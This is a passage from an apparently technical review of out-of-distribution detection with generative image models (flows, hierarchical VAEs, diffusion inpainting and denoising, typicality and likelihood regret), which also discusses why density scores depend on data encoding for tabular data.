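| MNIST vs Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 0.394 | 0.596 | 0.339 | 0.568 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |

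The method corrects both classic inversions without harming the reverse pairs, unlike the compressor score, but the evaluation measure partly guarantees this. AUROC normally describes a single score. Because this method has two thresholds, Kamkari and colleagues tried half a million combinations and, for each false-alarm rate, kept the one that caught the most OOD inputs. Some combinations set the LID threshold so low that it never flags anything, which leaves only the likelihood test, so the result can hardly fall below that of the raw likelihood. A real user must divide the permitted false alarms between the two tests without knowing which kind of OOD input will come, and would get somewhat worse results than those in the table.

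Kamkari and colleagues also compared OOD images with images generated by the model. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than its own samples in almost every comparison, with an AUROC of 0.014. Using two thresholds raised the AUROC to 0.950. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher likelihoods of OOD images to errors in the model. Kamkari and colleagues see their result as evidence against this explanation, because generated samples follow the model's distribution by construction. But the faulty model in Zhang and colleagues' example with a million familiar images would show the same pattern, because it almost never generates the unfamiliar images to which it gives higher probabilities. The experiment shows that high density can occur with low probability in the trained model, but it doesn't show whether the high density is an error.

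The weakest results are for datasets of similar complexity, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares the two-threshold method with diffusion models trained on the features of pretrained networks. It reports a large gap in favor of the diffusion models on CIFAR-100 and concludes that the LID of pixels cannot replace information about what an image depicts. However, the two-threshold method scored higher with CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data (0.945 compared with 0.806).

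### Later work on dimension and entropy

Newer estimators make LID cheaper to compute. One of them, FLIPD, measures how fast the log-density changes as noise is added. If $\rho_r$ is the model's density after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $e^r$, then for very small noise

$$\log \rho_r(x) \approx r\,(\mathrm{LID}(x) - D) + \text{constant},$$

so the slope gives the dimension. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, worked on the theory behind this estimator. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that LID is a lower bound on the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model. The loss can therefore serve as an estimate, which needs less memory and scales to models as large as Stable Diffusion 3.5.

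LID and compressed size measure different things. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) compares images that a diffusion model had memorised from CIFAR-10 with others that it had not, after matching the two groups by PNG size. A new LID estimator still separated them with an AUROC of 0.9987. A memorised image has low LID, even if it is full of detail, because the model can hardly vary it. However, this experiment tested memorisation rather than OOD detection. *SupLID* (2025) uses LID to find OOD objects in software that labels every pixel of a scene, but it estimates LID from neighbouring data points instead of a generative model.

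Kim and Yoon turned their finding about noisy house numbers into a detector that adds noise to every input before scoring it. A pretrained image classifier first measures how similar the input is to the closest training image, on a scale where 1 means identical features. Less similar inputs get stronger noise. With ResFlow, the method reached 0.992 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 1.000 on MNIST vs Fashion-MNIST, where the compressor score had failed.

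Most of this success comes from the classifier's features. The similarity alone, without any generative model, scored 0.995 and 1.000 on the same pairs. Replacing the image with noise of the chosen strength gave nearly the same scores, 0.994 and 1.000. The flow contributed more when the similarity was less reliable. In a simulation on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 with artificially weakened similarity values, the similarity alone scored 0.759, and adding the flow raised this to 0.816.

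## Building image structure into the architecture or the reconstruction

Subtracting a second score can reduce the influence of local smoothness on the likelihood. So can keeping only the part of the model's score that reflects whole objects, or changing the model's layers so that neighbouring pixels contribute less to its predictions. Diffusion models also allow detectors to replace the likelihood with a measure of how well a model trained on familiar images restores a damaged copy of a new one. The last three approaches need no reference model, but each relies on some regularity of images.

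### Scoring only the coarsest scale

Schirrmeister and colleagues had found that the last of Glow's three scales carries most of the information about whole objects, so they tried it alone as a score. Before each scale, Glow turns every 2 × 2 block of positions into a single position with four times as many channels. A 32 × 32 image thus becomes a grid of 16 × 16, then 8 × 8 and finally 4 × 4 positions. After each of the first two scales, part of the values, usually half, leave the network as a finished code $z_i$, and the rest, $h_i$, go on to the next scale. With $h_0 = x$, $y_i = (h_i, z_i)$ for the first two scales and $y_3 = z_3$, the log-likelihood is a sum of three contributions:

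$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i(x), \qquad c_i(x) = \log p_Z(z_i) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right|.$$

The detector flags an input as OOD when $c_3(x)$ is low. Many versions of Glow let the distribution of an earlier code depend on later ones, which would make the division between scales less clear. Schirrmeister and colleagues left this dependence out and saw no difference in bits per dimension.

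One experiment tested what the last code, $z_3$, represents by combining $z_3$ from a CIFAR-10 image with $z_1$ and $z_2$ from an image of a house number and decoding the result. The decoded picture showed the object from the CIFAR-10 image. The table gives the AUROC of each scale for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Full likelihood | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 | 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.135 | 0.929 |
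| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.703 | 0.565 | 0.828 |

On SVHN, the 4 × 4 scale does almost as well as the ratio to a general image model (0.939), without any extra training data. On CIFAR-100 it gains little, probably because both datasets show centred objects of similar kinds, whose overall shapes and colours overlap. Combining the two methods by subtracting the general model's score only at the 4 × 4 scale raised the AUROC to 0.661 on CIFAR-100 but lowered it to 0.836 on SVHN. The 4 × 4 scale contains little of the common local structure that the subtraction is meant to cancel.

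Last-scale scoring requires images that keep their content at lower resolution. Grouping pixels into 2 × 2 blocks separates texture from shape only because adjacent pixels usually belong to the same surface.

### Coupling layers with less access to neighbouring pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues changed the coupling layers so that they would predict hidden pixels less well in unfamiliar images. Horizontal masks keep the layers from using neighbouring pixels, but the layers can still pass information to each other. The team therefore designed a cycle mask, which divides the image into four quadrants. Each layer transforms one quadrant using only the previous one, so information about a quadrant must pass through all the others before it can help predict that quadrant.

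Their other change was a bottleneck in the network that computes the shift and scale. Two fully connected layers in the middle of this network reduce its features to $l$ numbers and expand them again. With $l = 10$, the network has far too little capacity to copy its input.

They compared the masks in RealNVP flows of identical size and tested the bottleneck separately.

| Coupling layers | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | CelebA vs SVHN |
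|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | digits score higher | house numbers score higher |
| Horizontal mask | digits still higher on average, but ranking improves | house numbers still higher on average, but ranking improves |
| Cycle mask | clothing higher on average | house numbers slightly higher |
| Narrow bottleneck | clothing much higher | house numbers slightly higher |

The baseline, a standard RealNVP, had AUROCs of only 0.108 and 0.063 on the two pairs. Kirichenko and colleagues present the improvements as histograms without AUROCs, which makes the gains hard to compare with those from other repairs. They acknowledge that the changes do not completely solve the problem.

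Narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits but left that of clothing about the same. The ranking on this dataset therefore improved with little loss of likelihood on clothing, whereas the fully connected Glow needed 1.9 more bits per dimension. The narrower bottleneck helped because, with $l = 10$, the network could no longer predict the hidden pixels of a digit accurately, and in the middle layers its predictions for digits looked like clothing.

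Either change works only if distant parts of an in-distribution image can be predicted from each other. Images of clothes and faces meet this condition well because they are centred and roughly symmetrical. A model with the cycle mask would have less to learn from in a collection of varied scenes.

### Upper layers of a hierarchical autoencoder

A variational autoencoder can also separate detail from content if it has several layers of hidden codes. A hierarchical VAE first draws a small top code $z_L$, then uses it to draw a larger code below, and so on down to $z_1$, from which it generates the image. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) uses a model for greyscale images in which the bottom code has 1,568 values and the two above it have 16 and 8, so the bottom code dominates the usual bound on the likelihood.

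Havtorn and colleagues found that bottom codes learn features general enough to reconstruct even unfamiliar images well. They therefore compare the usual bound $\mathcal{L}$ with a second one that ignores what the encoder found in the lowest $k$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k} \mid x)}\right].$$

Here the encoder $q$ supplies only the codes above layer $k$, and the model samples the lower ones from its own distribution given those. Details that are rare in the training data tend to disappear. In an example with faces, sunglasses first turn into ordinary glasses and then vanish as the model samples more of the layers.

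The score is the difference between the bounds, and a high value marks an input as OOD:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x).$$

Each bound equals $\log p(x)$ minus a divergence between two distributions over codes. Subtracting one bound from the other cancels $\log p(x)$, including the part due to an image's simplicity, and leaves the difference between the divergences.

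The table reports the average bounds in bits per dimension, so the score is the increase from the usual bound.

| Training data | Test images | $\mathcal{L}$ | $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ | $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.579 | 0.056 | 0.159 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.564 |
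| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.74 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 14.1 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.62 | 10.2 | 64.0 | 7.6 | 61.4 |

Digits have a better usual bound than clothing, but losing the bottom code lowers the bound five times as much for digits. The Fashion-MNIST values are low because the team reduced the pixels to black and white. For CIFAR-10, the result depends on $k$, with house numbers scoring lower on average than familiar images when $k = 1$ and higher when $k = 2$.

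The published AUROCs use whichever $k$ worked best on each OOD dataset, which a user could not know in advance. For practical use, Havtorn and colleagues suggest calculating the score for every $k$ and keeping the one that deviates most from its usual values on familiar images. With the best $k$, AUROC on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST rose from 0.268 to 0.964, and using 250 samples to tighten the bound raised it to 0.984. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the same kind of model reached 0.811, slightly below the 0.833 obtained by applying the compressor correction to it. BIVA, a larger model with ten layers of codes, reached 0.891.

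Havtorn and colleagues list their method among those with no OOD-specific assumptions, but they acknowledge that it would probably fail if OOD inputs differed in low-level statistics instead of content. The score depends on a property that photographs and drawings share: a few numbers determine what the picture shows, and most of the rest is generic detail.

### Filling in hidden patches

Reconstruction detectors measure how closely a model can reproduce an input. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) hide parts of an image and use a diffusion model to fill them in. They train the model only on in-distribution images, and it needs no retraining for this task.

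1. Divide the image into an 8 × 8 grid of patches and hide every other patch, as on a checkerboard. In a 32 × 32 image, each patch measures 4 × 4 pixels.
2. Start from a picture of pure noise.
3. Let the model remove a little of the noise, then replace the visible patches with those of the original image, noised to the same level. Repeat until no noise remains, so that the model fills the hidden patches to fit the visible ones.
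4. Measure the distance between the result and the original.
5. Swap the hidden and visible patches and start again. After ten rounds, take the median distance as the score.

A high score marks an input as OOD. The distance is LPIPS, which compares two images' features from a pretrained image network and agrees well with human judgements of similarity.

The mask has to leave enough of a familiar image visible for the model to restore it, and the right amount depends on the images. KMNIST, the OOD data in the last column, contains handwritten Japanese characters.

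| Mask | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | MNIST vs KMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating checkerboard, 4 × 4 | 0.987 | 0.923 |
| Alternating checkerboard, 8 × 8 | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| Alternating checkerboard, 16 × 16 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Random patches | 0.990 | 0.912 |
| Central square | 0.978 | 0.479 |

The central square mask covers a quarter of the image. In MNIST, that removes most of the digit, so the model cannot restore even a familiar image. With faces, the central square did slightly better than the 8 × 8 checkerboard, which reached 0.991 in a test on 100 faces and 100 ImageNet photographs. Faces are so regular that the area around the square largely determines what belongs inside it. Choosing a mask therefore requires knowing how far apart parts of an image can be and still predict each other.

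Across twelve pairs of datasets, the method averaged 0.907, compared with 0.581 for the diffusion model's likelihood. It scored only 0.607 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, and its 0.914 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 was below the likelihood's 0.974. The method requires data in which a missing patch can be predicted from the patches around it.

### Removing noise at many levels

Older reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, which compresses the image into a short code and expands it again. The code's length needs tuning for each dataset, because even familiar images come out badly if it is too short and the network can copy anything if it is too long. In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) avoid this choice by using noise to limit the information. A diffusion model can recover nearly all of a slightly noisy image, but from pure noise it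 can only generate a new one. The user can therefore vary the limit by changing the amount of noise, without retraining.

Their detector makes 100 copies of an image, adds a different amount of noise to each, and uses the model to remove the noise. It measures the distance between each result and the original with both mean squared error and LPIPS, which gives 200 distances. To put these on the same scale, it subtracts the average for held-out familiar images from each distance and divides by the standard deviation for those images. The score is the mean of the 200 scaled distances.

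This method reached 0.979 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, where an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.032, and 0.990 with the datasets swapped. Graham and colleagues also used mirrored and upside-down copies of the training images as OOD data. These copies have the same texture and complexity as the originals. Upside-down faces were easy to detect (0.933), but upside-down CIFAR-10 images were not (0.632), and detection of mirrored CIFAR-10 images was at chance level (0.505).

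The method relies on noise hiding small features before large ones. At moderate noise levels, an object's outline is still visible but its details are gone, and the model fills in details typical of its training data. In one example with a model trained on SVHN, house numbers stayed recognisable until about the middle of the noise range, while other images already looked wrong after a tenth of it.

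On medical images, this approach separates different types of scan well but misses some alterations within a single type. Graham and colleagues used a collection of six types of scan, such as hand X-rays and head CTs, training a model on each type and testing it on the others. Every AUROC was at least 0.993. In *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2023) set a harder task by altering brain and abdominal scans of the same type as the training data. A detector based on the same idea caught blurring and uneven brightness but had trouble with distorted anatomy, swapped patches and black slices. They concluded that the model "lacked anatomical awareness". Their version used a single noise level, processed each scan slice by slice and measured structural similarity instead of LPIPS, which may explain some of the misses.

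### What the distance measure contributes

The choice of distance matters as much as the diffusion model. The table compares AUROC for mean squared error and LPIPS in both detectors.

| Detector and pair | Squared error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.155 | 0.992 |
| Inpainting, KMNIST vs MNIST | 0.835 | 0.978 |
| Denoising, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.402 | 0.985 |
| Denoising, CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.703 | 0.505 |
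| Denoising, SVHN vs CelebA | 0.997 | 0.875 |

With squared error, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN shows the familiar inversion. Javid and colleagues prove that better training need not remove it. Let $P$ be the in-distribution data, $Q$ the OOD data, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ their densities after mixing each image $X$ with noise to give $X_t = \alpha_t X + \beta_t \epsilon$. If a perfect denoiser for $P$ restores $X$ in one step, the average error on OOD images minus that on familiar images is

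$$\Delta(t) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}_Q(X \mid X_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}_P(X \mid X_t)\big] + \frac{\beta_t^4}{\alpha_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big\|\nabla \log p_t(X_t) - \nabla \log q_t(X_t)\big\|^2.$$

The two covariance terms measure how uncertain the clean image remains given the noisy image. Their difference is negative if OOD images are easier to denoise. The last term measures the mismatch between the distributions and is never negative. The formula closely resembles the entropy identity for likelihoods, with denoising difficulty in place of entropy.

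In the Gaussian example from the discussion of entropy, the training data follow $N(0, I)$ and the OOD data follow $N(0, 0.25\,I)$. With $\alpha_t^2 = \beta_t^2 = 0.5$, the perfect denoiser for the training distribution has an average squared error of 0.5 per dimension on that distribution but only 0.3125 on the OOD data. The OOD data are easier to denoise, which lowers the error by 0.3, while the mismatch between the denoiser and the OOD data raises it by only 0.1125.

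LPIPS avoids much of this problem because it compares the textures and shapes that an image network responds to. A small error in the colour of a smooth wall adds little to the distance, while a false edge adds a lot. LPIPS therefore uses knowledge from images outside the training set, even though Liu and colleagues and Graham and colleagues call their detectors unsupervised. The benefit depends on which features the network has learned. With features from SimCLRv2, a different pretrained network, the inpainting detector's AUROC rose from 0.607 to 0.713 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 but fell from 0.978 to 0.920 on KMNIST vs MNIST.

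### Diffusion detectors in 2025 and 2026

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes a more recent move towards scores that skip the reconstruction and follow an image as the diffusion model's noising process changes it. An earlier paper, *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, also skips the reconstruction and divides the part of the likelihood bound that comes from low noise levels by the whole bound, to correct for image complexity.

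The detector DUO (Javid et al., November 2026) keeps the squared reconstruction error and adds a sensitivity score. It changes the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and records how strongly the features in a middle layer of the denoiser respond. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the responses' covariance matrix.

A simple model explains why a denoiser's sensitivity to small changes in its input still distinguishes OOD data when the reconstruction error is misleading. Suppose familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and OOD data lie on the plane halfway between them. Under heavy noise, a point could have come from either sheet, so the best denoiser predicts a point near the middle and restores the OOD data more accurately than the familiar data. But the correct sheet is most uncertain in the middle, so a small change in the input shifts the prediction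 most there.

DUO needs no OOD data to choose its settings, but it does use knowledge about images. It uses the layer whose sensitivity best separates familiar images from rotated and upside-down copies, which assumes that these copies are a useful substitute for unfamiliar content.

Javid and colleagues report these results on twelve dataset pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The times are per image on an A100 GPU.

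| Detector | Average AUROC | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.28 |
| EigenScore (2026) | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 9.48 |
| Denoising at many levels | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 3.62 |
| Inpainting | 0.771 | 0.821 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 190.85 |

The pair that exposed the problem in 2018 is thus close to solved. DUO also averaged 0.999 in a test that set larger photographs of human faces against animal faces and microscope images. Similar photographs remain difficult to tell apart, especially with CIFAR-100 as training data. On CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, DUO scored only 0.544, while an older detector called DiffPath scored 0.887. On SVHN vs CelebA, however, DiffPath scored only 0.328.

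Results for the same method also vary between papers. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists 0.390 for denoising at many levels on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, while the original paper reports 0.979 and Javid and colleagues report 0.944. The 0.390 is close to the 0.402 that Graham and colleagues got with squared error alone, so it may come from a version without LPIPS. For inpainting, Barkley and colleagues repeat the original paper's 0.992, but Javid and colleagues report 0.821.

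Barkley and colleagues list results on six pairs of small-image datasets. No pixel-based diffusion detector in their list averages above 0.901, but a simple distance between features from a large pretrained image network averages 0.991.

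## Why the image assumptions do not carry over

The repairs described so far add knowledge about images to a density that did not detect OOD inputs by itself. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density would not be enough, because its values depend on how the data are recorded. Images mostly follow one convention for recording brightness and colour, but the columns of a table have no common convention. Table rows also lack most of the properties that the image repairs use.

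### Density depends on the encoding

Let $f$ be an invertible re-encoding of the data, such as taking logarithms. The change-of-variables formula behind normalizing flows also gives the density of the re-encoded data:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

Re-encoding loses no information about the object, but it can reverse the order of two densities if it stretches some regions more than others.

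If the logarithm of a positive measurement, such as the concentration of a substance in blood, follows a standard Gaussian, the measurement's density in its original units is $\frac{1}{x\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\log x)^2)$.

| Measurement | Density in original units | Density after taking logs |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.37$ | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| $x = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The change also affects which values a detector flags. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a density threshold in the original units flags values below about 0.026 or above 5.2. After taking logs, it flags values below 0.14 or above 7.1. A reading of 0.1 therefore raises an alarm only on the log scale, and a reading of 6 only in the original units. Both detectors use the exact density, so better training would not settle which one is right.

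Converting grams to milligrams causes no such trouble, because it divides every density by the same factor. Only nonlinear changes can alter the ranking.

Le Lan and Dinh show how far such changes can go. One can replace each value with its cumulative probability given the earlier values,

$$f_d(x) = P(X_d \le x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}).$$

One way to re-encode a single column of data is to replace each value with its percentile. Under weak conditions, the same approach extended to several columns makes the new variables uniform on a cube, so every point has density 1 and no density threshold can separate normal from abnormal. Other re-encodings can produce almost any ranking of the points by density. With two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

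Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that practitioners rarely distort their inputs this much, but they also give an example with ordinary pixel values. In an artificial image, nearly all the pixels are close to black, with colour values spread over a cube ten levels wide. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and the white pixels occupy a cube one level wide. Dividing probability by volume gives both groups a density of about 0.001. A particular dark grey, which accounts for one pixel in ten thousand, has a density of 0.0001. A density threshold would therefore flag only the grey pixels, even though people see white specks on a dark background.

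Zhang and colleagues object that re-encoding cannot move an impossible input into the support of the data, because such an input has zero density in every encoding. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes every image possible. In a table with few columns, overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is hard to deny, since a sick patient can have the same recorded values as a healthy one.

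Categorical data has probabilities instead of densities, and these change when categories are grouped, though not when they are renamed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model of breeds gives the typical dog a probability 100 times lower than the typical cat, while a model of species gives them equal probability. A hospital makes the same choice of categories when it records diagnoses as thousands of detailed codes or as a few broad groups.

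Pixel values are partly arbitrary because cameras and software process the light before storing it, but the datasets in the usual image comparisons share a scale from 0 to 255, and researchers rarely transform it nonlinearly. In a table, the designer chooses how to represent each column. Income, for example, can be an amount, a logarithm or a bracket. Two analysts who represent the same patients' data differently could therefore flag different people, even if both have perfect models.

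### Typicality tests

The typicality test and likelihood regret are both designed to work without assuming a specific property of the data, such as a background or smoothness. They need only a trained model and in-distribution examples.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* applies its test to a batch of $M$ inputs. The statistic is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(x_m) - \hat{\mathbb{H}}\right|,$$

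where $\hat{\mathbb{H}}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, one draws many batches of size $M$ from held-out data, computes $\hat{\epsilon}$ for each and takes the 99th percentile. The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test flagged.

| Model, training data and OOD data | $M = 2$ | $M = 10$ | $M = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
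| Glow, Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST vs NotMNIST | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST vs NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST vs NotMNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The classic inversions are easy to detect with ten images at a time, but hard with two. This is a serious limitation for tables, where a single patient or payment often needs its own decision. Larger batches do not always help. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. A Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same likelihoods as faces, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ was even smaller for the CIFAR-10 images than for held-out faces. The outcome also depends on the model. In the NotMNIST rows, the test easily detected the letters with a VAE but failed to detect them with PixelCNN.

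Typicality still depends on the encoding. In the blood example, with $M = 1$ and the exact density, $\hat{\epsilon}$ in the original units is 1.0 for $x = 0.37$ and 0.5 for $x = 1$. After taking logs, the values are 0 and 0.5, respectively, so the order flips again. After conversion to percentiles, $\hat{\epsilon}$ is zero for every value.

Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on the feature examined. Draws from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, and the average of their coordinates is close to zero. The origin is therefore typical by average but highly atypical by distance. The point whose coordinates are all 1 has exactly the right distance but an atypical average of 1. In this case, the formal definition of the typical set selects points by their distance from the origin, but only because it uses the density.

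Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, found a further problem using synthetic data with no image structure. They drew samples from a mixture of 20 well-separated Gaussians in 100 dimensions and trained five 20-component Gaussian mixtures on them. Each model used only about 12 of its components, so it also covered some of the empty space between the true clusters. Nearly all the real samples were typical under the learned models, but only about 40% of the samples from each learned model were typical under the true distribution. A test based on one of these models would therefore accept many points that the true distribution would almost never produce. Laine and Tomlin propose training several models and accepting an input only if it is typical under all of them. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but it does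 not determine which encoding to use.

### Likelihood regret

Likelihood regret, which Xiao and colleagues designed for VAEs, measures how much the model's score for an input improves when the encoder adapts to that input. A VAE's encoder learns to find good hidden codes for the training data as a whole, so Xiao and colleagues expect its codes to be nearly optimal for familiar images and less so for unfamiliar ones.

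1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the input with the trained VAE.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder for this one input, by gradient steps that raise the likelihood bound.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first value.

A large improvement marks the input as OOD. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the bound, $\theta^*$ the trained decoder, $q^*$ the trained encoder's distribution over codes and $\hat{q}$ the best distribution for this input, the score is

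$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x; \theta^*, \hat{q}) - \mathcal{L}(x; \theta^*, q^*).$$

The method raised AUROC on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST from 0.201 to 0.988. The next table shows AUROC for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Raw likelihood | Regret, encoder adjusted | Regret, encoder and decoder adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.195 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.468 |
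| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.488 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.002 |

Regret remains weak on LSUN and CelebA, whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10. The last column shows that success depends on which parts of the model may adapt to the image. A decoder that adapts to a single image can fit almost anything, so a better score no longer indicates that the image is unfamiliar. When the decoder is fixed, the short hidden code limits how much the score can improve.

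Regret therefore relies on a property of the model instead of the data. It measures the encoder's error, so an encoder that found the best code for every input would always give zero regret. The method also needs a code much shorter than the input, which is easy to achieve for an image with 3,072 values, but a table with ten columns leaves less room for compression. However, regret is less sensitive than the density to how the data are encoded. It is the difference between two bounds for the same input, so the change-of-variables factor cancels if one carries the same model over to the new encoding. Training a new VAE on the re-encoded data could still give different results.

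### What the density leaves open

Li and colleagues mainly criticise OOD detectors based on classifiers, but they extend the argument to generative models. A detector should estimate whether an input is more likely to come from some other distribution than from the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\mathrm{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\mathrm{in} \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)} \cdot \frac{P(\mathrm{OOD})}{P(\mathrm{in})}.$$

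A generative model gives only $p_{\mathrm{in}}$. The ratio also depends on a second distribution, which the training data do not describe, so it can be high or low for the same input.

Their example uses in-distribution data from $N(0, 1)$ and OOD data from $N(2, 1)$. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean $\mu$. It fits the training data best at $\mu = 0$, but it detects OOD data best as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, because the score then falls steadily as $x$ rises. The table gives the exact AUROCs and adds a second possible OOD distribution.

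| Model | OOD data from $N(2, 1)$ | OOD data from $N(-2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| True density, $\mu = 0$ | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| $\mu$ far below zero | 0.921 | 0.079 |

A model that fits the training data poorly can therefore be the best detector for one kind of OOD input and nearly the worst for another, while the true density is a compromise between the two kinds.

Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that, for practically any score that depends on a single input and the true training distribution, there is some OOD distribution on which the score does no better than guessing. Their example for a density score takes two independent standard Gaussian values and flips the sign of the second whenever the signs differ. The two values then always have the same sign, but each point keeps its distance from the origin and hence its density. Both density and typicality score 0.5 on this pair of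 distributions. In a table, the change could represent a fault that links two previously unrelated sensors.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that density gives the highest possible AUROC if the OOD data are uniform. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score catches more OOD inputs at a given false-alarm rate than the ratio $p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$. If $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ is a constant $c$, the ratio is $c/p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$, which ranks inputs exactly as low density does.

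Density is optimal when the out-of-distribution data is uniform, but uniformity is not necessary. It is enough that the ratio $p_{\mathrm{out}}/p_{\mathrm{in}}$ rises as $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ falls. If the in-distribution data comes from $N(0, 1)$, this holds when the out-of-distribution data comes from a wider Gaussian with the same mean. A narrower one, as in the earlier example with two Gaussians, reverses the ranking.

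This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' argument because it replaces the missing knowledge of $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ with an assumption. The assumption also depends on the encoding. Values spread evenly over the original units of the blood measurement are not spread evenly over its logarithm. A user who thresholds the density in the original units implicitly assumes that OOD values are spread evenly over those units, while a user who takes logs first implicitly assumes that they are spread evenly over orders of magnitude. Järve and colleagues suspect that there is always an encoding that makes the OOD data uniform, but finding it would require knowing the OOD data.

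For images, uniform OOD data are random noise, which Glow does detect easily, but pictures of house numbers are very different from noise. In a table, arbitrary readings from a broken sensor would be closer to the assumption that OOD data are uniform.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, interpret the image repairs in the same way. Each replaces the unknown $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ with a proxy, a distribution chosen to stand for OOD data. Bishop's rule uses a constant. Others use a model of corrupted images, the distribution implied by a compressor, or a model of general images. A further method uses an autoregressive model that conditions only on a small neighbourhood of each pixel. Dividing by this model's likelihood is meant to remove the local patterns that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

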